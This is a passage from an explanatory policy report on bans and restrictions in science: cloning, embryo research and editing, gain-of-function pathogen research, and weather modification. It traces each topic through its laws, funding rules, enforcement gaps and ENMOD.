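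Other laws were too broad. Mitochondrial replacement, the treatment for inherited disease that Cook-Deegan cited in warning against premature bans, shares a step with cloning. A doctor moves the nucleus from the mother's egg into a donor's emptied egg, which has healthy mitochondria. The father's sperm still supplies half of the nuclear genes, so the child is not a clone.

German criminal law and British licensing rules probably blocked the transfer. Cook-Deegan was less sure about Denmark, because its law covered manipulating embryos and the transfer takes place before there is an embryo. The American committee on recombinant DNA might not have needed to review the technique, since it splices no genes. Four countries with broadly similar worries about inherited genetic change would therefore have given a couple four different answers, none of which depended on whether the treatment was safe.

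Britain later changed its rules to allow the procedure, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after it. American doctors still can't offer it. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced a birth after a version of the technique. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico. The FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure the following year, when the child was more than a year old.

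Herzog and Parson point out that some laws are written too narrowly to cover newer cloning methods. The hard case today is the embryo model, a cluster of stem cells that organises itself and behaves for several days much like an embryo implanting in the womb. According to McKay's *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (2026), no American law determines when such a model counts as an embryo.

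### The people who said they had done it

Clonaid, a company set up by the leader of the Raelian movement, made the most famous claim to have cloned a human being. Raelians believe that visitors from another planet created life on Earth. FDA investigators inspected a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia in 2001, and the company agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States. In December 2002 its director, Brigitte Boisselier, announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born in another country. She promised independent DNA tests, but Michael Guillen, a journalist who had agreed to arrange them, gave up within two weeks because nobody would let his experts near the family. Boisselier said the parents feared that a court would take the child away.

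Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone. In 2009 he claimed to have helped produce three cloned children but would not identify them, citing their privacy.

Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility researcher in Kentucky who had once worked with Antinori, claimed less. In 2004 he said he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman who did not become pregnant. In 2009 he said he had transferred eleven cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out* (Vaughn, 2026) presents a 2020 interview with Zavos, but its title overstates the results he reported.

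Zavos's story is the most believable of the three because he reported failure, which we would expect from the animal figures. But even if it is true, he may not have broken any law. He reportedly worked at a secret laboratory outside the United States, probably in a country with no ban on cloning, so this would be a case of leakage rather than evasion.

It would be easy to prove that a child was a clone, because a laboratory could compare two DNA samples in a few days. Clonaid and Antinori wanted publicity and had every reason to allow a test, so their failure to do so for more than twenty years counts heavily against them. The argument is weaker against somebody who wanted a cloned child and no attention. Such a person would still have needed a skilled team and, if the monkey results are any guide, dozens of surrogate mothers. (Whether the law or this difficulty explains the absence of clones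 is a separate question.)

### Where the embryo research went

Clonaid and Zavos didn't depend on federal grants, so Clinton's order could not have stopped them. Congress had already had more than two decades of evidence that funding restrictions don't stop privately funded work. American policy on fetal and embryo research is the clearest case of leakage in the five histories, because private clinics carried on while federally funded scientists obeyed the restrictions.

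The first restriction, in 1974, followed press reports of Scandinavian experiments on tissue from aborted fetuses and the discovery that NIH was paying for some fetal research. The national commission that Congress set up recommended a workable compromise, under which researchers would treat a fetus that a woman planned to abort the same as one she planned to carry to term, and would expose it to no more than minimal risk unless the research might help it. Because fixed rules would not suit every case, the commission also wanted a board that could approve exceptions and consider IVF research.

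In 1979 that board judged some IVF research acceptable, but the health secretary never accepted its recommendations. The board lapsed because the government gave its budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics. Otis Bowen, health secretary under Ronald Reagan, intended to replace it but left office just before he could sign the papers.

The next opportunity to fund embryo research came in 1994, after Congress had lifted its own restriction. An NIH panel recommended which embryo research the government should fund, and the agency's advisers endorsed the recommendations. Within hours, Clinton announced that the government would not pay for creating embryos for research. Republicans had won control of Congress that November, and their 1996 spending rule, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, cut off federal money both for creating embryos for research and for research that destroyed them.

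The restriction hurt science. Herzog and Parson describe researchers who had to abandon promising projects, move somewhere with fewer restrictions on funding, or work in ways that might not be legal. Early-stage research suffered most, because it was too far from a product to interest investors. Mark Hughes, a geneticist whose embryo work overlapped with a federally funded project, lost his federal support.

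But the funding restriction didn't stop embryo research or IVF. California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research in 2004, and the Oregon team that obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013 used non-federal funds. IVF became ordinary medicine. In 2023 it accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Patients' fees pay for whatever helps a clinic produce pregnancies, but they are a less reliable source of money for basic research on how embryos develop and what might harm them. The federal government could have funded and supervised that research.

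### The rule that a scientist did break

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, to try to make the children resistant to HIV. At an international summit in November 2018, he said that twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born with edited genomes (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

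Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade doctors to implant genetically altered embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice instead and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned embryo. His experiment, which involved no cloning, had therefore led to a much stricter law on cloning.

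He Jiankui's case suggests that rules are hard to enforce without inspectors. He recruited couples, edited embryos and saw a pregnancy through to birth before the authorities intervened. They found out when they did largely because he wanted credit for the result, as Martin Cline had wanted credit for his gene therapy in 1980. Someone willing to keep the result private might have escaped notice.

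### Companies that want to edit embryos

American law on edited embryos also depends on a spending rule, but unlike the ban on funding embryo research, this one denies money to the regulator instead of the researcher. Every year for about a decade, Congress has added roughly a hundred words to a spending bill to stop the FDA from considering any proposal for a clinical study with gene-edited embryos. Such a study needs the FDA's permission, so the rule binds even a company that has never received a federal grant. Ben Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar, told Undark that the amendment had "held a line" and bought time for a proper debate, though he thinks scientists are losing interest in having one.

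Several companies now want to produce gene-edited babies. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first company to say publicly that it planned to do so. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict". She then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States, with independent ethical oversight. By September it was testing its technology on cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

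The companies have three ways forward. They can ask Congress to drop the rule, as Manhattan Genomics did. They can go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that a company called Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Or they can look for a gap in American law. *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, says that Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibition by using state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing tools, forbids licensees to use them to make inherited changes in humans.

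Embryo editing is improving. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported in June that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. The biggest remaining problem is mosaicism, in which the tool edits only some of an embryo's cells or edits them differently from one another. A doctor can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so the test can miss faulty edits in the rest.

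The medical need for embryo editing is also small. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. A 2019 analysis of nineteen disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass the disease to every embryo. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the entrepreneur Max Berry argued that editing embryos made sense only for enhancement, and that with enough money a company could do it abroad within one to two years.

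In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members edit cells in existing patients, whose children do not inherit the changes, and they fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage their field. The biotechnology industry reasoned in much the same way about cloning in 1997, though the safety problems are also real. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium after a laboratory at Columbia University reported a more precise way of editing embryos. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued for waiting at least ten years.

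The three organisations have not been consistent about how their moratorium would end. The original call was for ten years. When they repeated it that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they said editing must remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical reason and evidence of safety over several generations. They want that evidence to come first from monkeys or other primates. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so a study of several generations could easily outlast the ten years.

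## Why have restrictions on gain-of-function research been lifted and reimposed?

American restrictions on gain-of-function research keep coming back because officials have never settled which experiments are too dangerous to do. After an alarm, scientists or the government stop some of the work, write rules and then allow it to resume. The rules have usually left the hardest judgements to the agencies that fund the research, so the argument starts again after the next alarm. The alarms so far have been two flu papers in 2011, a run of laboratory accidents in 2014 and the covid-19 pandemic.

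In genetics, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Genentech's insulin-making bacteria had gained a function, for example, and were harmless. The restrictions target only the much smaller group of experiments that may make a germ more dangerous. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the term's double meaning complicated American policy and public debate for a decade. Scientists do the riskier work to learn how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments before an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

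Opponents of the research fear accidents and misuse. An infected worker or faulty equipment could let an altered germ out of the laboratory, or someone could use the published results to make the germ on purpose. Better laboratories reduce the risk of accidents but do little to prevent misuse, because someone who has read the results can work anywhere.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What could continue | How it ended |
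|---|---|---|---|
| Flu researchers' pause, January 2012 | The 39 signatories, by their own promise | All other flu research | The signatories ended it in January 2013 |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Researchers with US federal money | Private work; urgent federal work with an agency head's approval | A review framework replaced it in December 2017 |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Researchers funded by the US health department | Anything that passed review | The 2025 order overtook it |
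| Oversight policy, May 2024 | Institutions with federal life-science money | Anything that passed review | The 2025 order stopped it a day before it took effect |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Researchers with federal money | Private work; exceptions reported to the White House | Suspension still in force, pending agency guidance |
| Funding ban, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science money | Private work; most purely computational work | No end date; review at least every four years |

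### The flu researchers' pause

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had made versions that could spread between ferrets, the mammals that flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that could be misused, read the two draft papers. It recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone do harm, but its recommendation was not binding. In March 2012, after seeing revised drafts, the board voted in favor of publishing both papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 to 6 for the other.

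By then the researchers had stopped work. In January thirty-nine of them, including the lead authors of both papers, promised that for sixty days they would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live strains that already spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, called it "a pity that it has come to this". He acknowledged that the organisers were worried about governments stopping the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

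In March the group extended the pause indefinitely. In October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that some countries had now reviewed their safety conditions and that researchers with approval there should resume. The full group ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (2013). The letter made exceptions for countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States, and for American-funded work abroad. Its signatories conceded that the work carried risks but thought the benefits greater, because a virus that spreads between mammals might emerge in nature anyway.

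The US health department issued its rules for H5N1 funding that February. A proposal had to meet seven conditions and pass a review above the level of the funding agency. The first condition, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could be produced by natural evolution. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it protects nobody from a natural outbreak, and the laboratory that makes it becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

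### Why the 1974 pause had worked better

The flu researchers had followed the example of the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA, but they were much less successful. Both groups wanted to keep control of their own field, so self-interest alone can't explain the difference.

The biologists raised the alarm themselves and asked colleagues not to begin certain experiments, whereas the flu researchers stopped after they had made the viruses, while outsiders were objecting to publication. Herzog and Parson conclude from the flu researchers' statements that the researchers saw unfounded fear as the main problem and the pause as a chance to educate the public. Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic writing in *Nature*, complained that many of the researchers had "engaged in an academic exercise of self-justification" when they should have been asking for advice.

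The biologists also achieved more with their pause. They left Asilomar with containment rules, which scientists could develop further without doing the suspended experiments. When the flu researchers announced that they would resume work, nobody had completed the risk assessment that NIH had called for, and most countries had no specific rules. Herzog and Parson found only one meeting in the period that included a wider range of people. There, a past president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, said that lifting the pause was probably more dangerous than keeping it.

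Later evidence also helped the biologists, because gene splicing turned out to be safer than people had feared. The flu researchers could hardly hope for the same, since their experiments were designed to find out what would help a deadly virus spread. (Even Asilomar didn't calm everybody, as the Cambridge hearings and the bills in Congress showed.)

### Accidents bring a federal pause

In 2014 American government laboratories reported several safety failures. They had shipped live anthrax bacteria in samples that should have been inactivated, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. They also found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. None of this was gain-of-function research, but it made assurances about safety at other laboratories harder to believe, because these laboratories should have had the best procedures in the country.

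Scientists disagreed about whether to restrict the research. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail work that created potential pandemic germs until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that researchers could do the work safely. They also thought the risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately, because such research often produces unexpected results.

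On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It applied to every federal agency, so a scientist turned down by one could not go to another. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses that necessary research did not qualify unless it was also urgent. The administration could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

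According to Herzog and Parson, the pause affected only about two dozen experiments. Some researchers said it threatened routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and slowed the response to MERS.

The 2014 funding pause was to end once the government adopted a new policy after a "robust and broad deliberative process". Officials expected this to take a year, but it took three. The National Academies held two international meetings, a contractor analysed the risks and benefits, and the biosecurity board made recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its framework that December. The 2014 pause managed risk better than the flu researchers' pause because the assessment was finished before funding resumed, but the framework that replaced it had weaknesses.

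### Who decides which experiments count?

Under the 2017 framework, a panel at the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals, but it could review only those that funding agencies sent. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. That could mean few experiments were dangerous or that NIH referred too few for review.

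The case of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, shows how much depended on the referral. EcoHealth passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the work was not reasonably likely to produce an enhanced pandemic germ, so it did not refer the work to the panel. As a precaution, NIH required EcoHealth to report any altered virus that grew faster than a set benchmark.

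In January 2023 the health department's inspector general found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. NIH learned that a virus had met the benchmark only from a progress report that EcoHealth submitted late, and did not follow up until nearly two years after the report was due. The department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and in January 2025 barred it from federal money for five years. EcoHealth disputed the allegations.

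Britschgi counts the Wuhan experiments as gain-of-function research that NIH kept funding during the 2014 pause and that the panel should later have reviewed. Some people inside NIH apparently had doubts at the time. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that sued for the documents, describes informal deliberations before NIH cleared the work. None of this settles the separate dispute over where the covid-19 virus came from.

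The EcoHealth findings expose a problem with any rule of this kind. If the rule requires review only when an experiment is expected to produce something dangerous, a funder can honestly predict that it won't and skip the review. A rule based on the actual result requires the government to hear about it quickly, and by then the virus already exists.

The framework also did not cover research without government funding. In 2022 Boston University scientists faced questions about an experiment with the covid-19 virus. University officials said the rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Embryo research without federal funding had escaped restrictions in the same way.

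In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It required stricter review for more experiments, including work on extinct viruses. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the final version as narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects. Epstein considered it a serious omission that the policy had dropped the No Blue Sky principle. The policy also left the funding agencies to decide which proposals needed the stricter review.

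The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. Nobody found out how well it worked, because President Trump signed an order on 5 May to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### The forty suspended projects

The White House's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and in places with inadequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. They had 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research. They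 missed the first two deadlines, and the replacement policy came out almost eleven months late.

Meanwhile, the suspension applied to research that met the order's definition of dangerous. The research had to seek or achieve any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and it had to be research that "could result in significant societal consequences", which the order did not define. In June 2025 NIH told researchers to check their own projects against the definition, and in July it suspended funding for forty projects.

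About half of the halted projects involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. Experts do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. But a scientist who studies how the bacterium survives a drug may well produce bacteria that resist it, and drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes. A cautious official could therefore stop the project, while another could decide that the consequences for society were too small to count. Officials also halted studies of antibodies, proteins that help the body fight infection, although the researchers were not working directly with a germ.

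Critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list as much as the research's defenders did, because it included hardly any work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition. He accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report them. Ebright inferred the motive from the omissions, and NIH said it strongly supported the order. Still, the suspension seems to have stopped a good deal of fairly safe research while missing much of the work that had prompted it.

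Two advisers whom NIH had hired to help with the new rules were dismissed in August. One of them, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, said the internal arguments were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government dated its new policy 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the following, if the result could seriously harm society:

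- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A 2012 US policy had a similar list of seven effects. It required extra review for research with any of these effects, but only if the research used one of fifteen specified germs and toxins. The 2026 policy covers every biological agent and replaces the review with a ban.

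A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first item. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would be a microbe engineered from the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that it could threaten all life on Earth, though the danger remains theoretical. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against such research and that some scientists considered a ban premature. The footnote is one of the clearest examples of a restriction aimed at a speculative harm, although it only withholds federal money.

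Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but does not clearly fall under the ban, goes to a new independent board. The board should decide within 90 days whether the project stays outside the banned category. Its experts will come from fields such as microbiology, biosafety and law enforcement. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has argued that the board will stop funding agencies from assessing their own work. However, the board only makes recommendations, and the agencies still have to spot any risky proposals that applicants fail to declare.

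Every applicant for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the proposed work could be dangerous gain-of-function research. The board may audit up to 25% of the negative statements, but it doesn't have to audit any. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to be such research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Even failing to recognise such a result can lead to the policy's penalties, including the five-year loss of eligibility, so an honest mistake could in principle be punished.

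Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

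The policy does little to regulate private laboratories. The 2025 order had demanded a strategy for privately funded research within 180 days, but the policy instead asks a working group to "explore" one. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins, whoever pays for the work. But the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the full Senate's calendar in September 2025, would create a statutory board, but the board would review only proposals for federal funding.

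### Too strict, too loose or both

Supporters of the ban think some experiments can't be justified, whatever scientists might learn from them. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. Ebright wanted the restrictions to apply in the United States as well as in China, because a virus made in either country would be equally dangerous.

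Microbiologists fear that the ban will reach much further. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) said that shutting down research in several of the categories would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wants the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also points out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict its outcome.

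Lipsitch has campaigned for stricter rules, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as professional self-defence. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he says officials might apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

The policy's text supports him. It says that dangerous gain-of-function research should not be done "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition says that some research will help to develop medicines and vaccines, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the harm. One official could read the footnote as a reason to approve a study that another would think banned. The policy also draws only a thin line between forbidden work, which carries a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, and work that needs review, which "could potentially" lead to one. It does define serious harm to society,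 but its examples range from overwhelmed hospitals to lost farm exports.

Agencies could settle some of this in their guidance, though the policy sets the deadline for it at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. In a notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within 120 days and kept the flagged projects on hold until then. That deadline passed in November 2026, and NIH does not appear to have published the guidance by early December. Comments on its separate draft policy on laboratory safety closed on 19 October. The suspension will end when the guidance is out and the review board is in place, and the forty projects can then go through the new process.

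## Did bans on weather modification change what anyone did?

It is much harder to name anyone stopped by a ban on weather modification than by the 2025 order on gain-of-function research, which halted forty projects. The United States had ended its rainmaking campaign in Indochina before governments agreed on a treaty against that kind of warfare. The three American states that have outlawed cloud seeding had no seeding programmes to close, and the dry western states that do seed clouds are paying for more of it.

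### How cloud seeding works, and how well

Many clouds contain water that stays liquid below its normal freezing point. In cloud seeding, operators add fine particles, usually of silver iodide, to such a cloud. Droplets freeze around the particles, and the ice crystals grow until they fall as snow or rain. Operators also seed clouds to reduce hail. The effects are local and short-lived.

Researchers have struggled to measure cloud seeding's effect because they can't know how much rain the same cloud would have produced without it. In the 1960s, a US government experiment called Project Stormfury tried to change the strength of hurricanes, but scientists couldn't tell whether the experiment had changed the storms or they had changed naturally. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, still describes research on the effectiveness of seeding as limited,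 according to *Florida’s attorney general said state is ‘under attack’ from weather modification* (Tuquero, 2025).

Others are more confident that seeding works. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) refers to "an established body of scientific evidence" for it, though Hester and Segall are lawyers arguing against bans. The Salt Lake Tribune reported in August 2026 that new data on effectiveness had encouraged states to spend more on seeding. Seeding suits some places better than others. Florida's clouds, for example, contain relatively little supercooled water.

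A ban on weather modification is harder to enforce because an inspector who finds rain in a gauge can't tell whether somebody caused it. The authorities therefore have to catch the person releasing the particles.

### Rainmaking over Indochina

The American military is the only one known to have seeded clouds as a weapon. The Central Intelligence Agency began the programme in 1963, according to Vöneky's *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War* (2020), and the US Air Force was involved from 1967 to 1972. Aircraft seeded clouds over North Vietnam, South Vietnam and Laos to increase rainfall and lengthen the monsoon. Commanders wanted to make roads impassable, flood supply routes and hamper anti-aircraft missiles. There were also reports of a chemical agent that would make the rain acidic enough to damage radars and trucks.

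The rainmaking campaign was secret, and officials in the Johnson administration disagreed about whether it was legal. No treaty specifically prohibited it. On 3 July 1972 the journalist Seymour Hersh exposed the campaign in *The New York Times*, and a Senate subcommittee opened hearings three weeks later. In July 1973 the Senate passed a resolution urging the government to seek a treaty banning the use of any environmental modification as a weapon of war, and banning research and experiments towards such weapons.

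The United States and the Soviet Union announced at a Moscow summit in July 1974 that they wanted to overcome the dangers of environmental warfare, and in August 1975 they submitted identical draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting convention, ENMOD, in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It opened for signature in May 1977 and came into force in October 1978. Vöneky attributes the speed of the talks to the superpowers' shared aims and to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which gave the drafters a model.

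### What the treaty forbids

ENMOD's members promise not to make "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques against one another. The treaty defines these as techniques that change the earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The ban applies only if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators recorded what they meant by those words in a separate set of understandings:

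- Widespread effects cover an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
- Severe effects seriously disrupt or harm human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Any one of these is enough, so the threshold is much lower than in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war. That addition uses nearly the same words to protect the environment, but it requires the damage to be widespread, severe and long-term all at once, and "long-term" means a decade or more. Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?* quotes a delegate at the 1976 negotiations who had looked for hostile acts that ENMOD would still allow and found only small ones, such as creating or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. Some governments nevertheless tried to remove the threshold altogether, during the negotiations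 and again at later reviews, but could not get consensus, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

The ban applies only when another member is actually harmed, so it doesn't protect states that haven't joined or cover damage to the high seas. The attacker must also have meant to change the environment, which excludes shelling that happens to set off a landslide, but need not have intended the full extent of the damage.

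Vöneky thinks the treaty covers cloud seeding of the kind used in Indochina. An army that lengthened a monsoon over a large area would probably meet the tests for size and duration. The victim would still have to show that the seeding had caused any flooding, and scientists have trouble proving that seeding caused an effect even in their own experiments.

Peaceful weather modification remains legal, and ENMOD even requires its members to share scientific information about it. A government can therefore keep aircraft, crews and silver iodide for watering crops, and could use them in a war. Vöneky argues that a state can't escape the ban merely by declaring a peaceful purpose, because the purpose has to be plausible. She also reads the treaty as forbidding the development of techniques for hostile use, although its text omits the explicit ban on research that the Senate had proposed.

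### No complaint in almost fifty years

ENMOD provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The United States, Russia, China and Britain are all members and can veto the Council's decisions, so a complaint against any of them would almost certainly fail. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties*, list much stronger provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention, including a permanent organisation that can suspend a violator's rights.

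No state appears ever to have lodged a complaint under the treaty. When the members reviewed it in 1984, they noted that nobody had needed the complaint procedures. The second review conference found that the members had faithfully kept their main promise, according to a draft resolution of the United Nations (1992). Vöneky reports that the committee of experts had never met by 2020. There has been no third review. When the Secretary-General asked the members in 2013 whether they wanted one, fewer than ten of the 78 parties said yes.

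One interpretation is that the norm against weather warfare held. The United States had used rainmaking as a weapon for years before the ENMOD treaty, so the treaty banned something at least one military had wanted to do. No government is known to have done it since. In 1992 the American delegation said that ENMOD reflected an international consensus against using the environment as an instrument of war.

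But ENMOD can't have stopped the Indochina campaign, which had ended four years before the General Assembly adopted the treaty. Exposure may have helped to end it. Governments may then have found it easy to give up a weapon whose effects they could neither measure nor aim. The treaty's understandings list earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents among the effects it forbids states to cause. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat, objected in 1982 that no rational army would cause such things because it couldn't confine the damage to the enemy, and later writers have called the treaty a "toothless tiger".

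The silence is also only weak evidence that everyone has complied. The Air Force seeded clouds for about five years before the newspapers found out, and ENMOD gives its members no way to look for a similar programme today.

Jarose thinks the critics have misread the treaty. She shows that some of their agreement comes from repetition: a 1989 book relied on Goldblat alone, a 1993 article relied on the book, and a 2004 article relied on the 1993 one. The list of earthquakes and tsunamis was only a set of extreme examples, she argues, and the drafters meant to cover simple methods too, such as burning forests or diverting rivers. The 1992 review conference supported her in part by agreeing that the use of herbicides could break the treaty if it upset a region's ecological balance. Other scholars prefer a narrower reading. Most of them hold that the burning of oil wells in the Gulf War fell outside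 ENMOD, because the wells were man-made. (Iraq had signed the treaty but never ratified it.)

Jarose's reading would make ENMOD more important and its record worse. Her main example is the destruction of the Kakhovka Dam in Ukraine, which flooded a huge area and carried oil and toxic metals into the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine are both members of ENMOD, and she concludes that Russia probably violated it if it destroyed the dam on purpose. Yet nobody seems to have complained under the treaty. If ENMOD bans only artificial storms and earthquakes, members have given up almost nothing by obeying it. If it also bans deliberate floods and fires, it forbids some things armies want to do, and the lack of complaints may show only that members have forgotten the treaty or think it useless.

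### Licences and reports

For most of the past half-century, American governments tracked weather modification at home instead of forbidding it. A 1972 federal law requires anyone who seeds clouds to report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days before they start. NOAA collects the reports but can't refuse permission or set conditions. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office estimated that 78 per cent of initial reports contained at least one error, and found that NOAA had no written guidance for checking them.

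States have held the power to prohibit weather modification, and several western states license cloud seeding much as they license other uses of natural resources. Florida began requiring a licence in 1957, when citrus growers in three counties tried seeding and then gave up. The state's environment department told Tuquero that it had never received an application. So as far as anyone can tell, the rule had no effect in the 68 years before the legislature replaced it with a ban.

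### Florida looks for offenders

Hester and Segall count 133 bills introduced in 38 states since 2023 that would prohibit weather modification, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) or both. Most have failed. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025.

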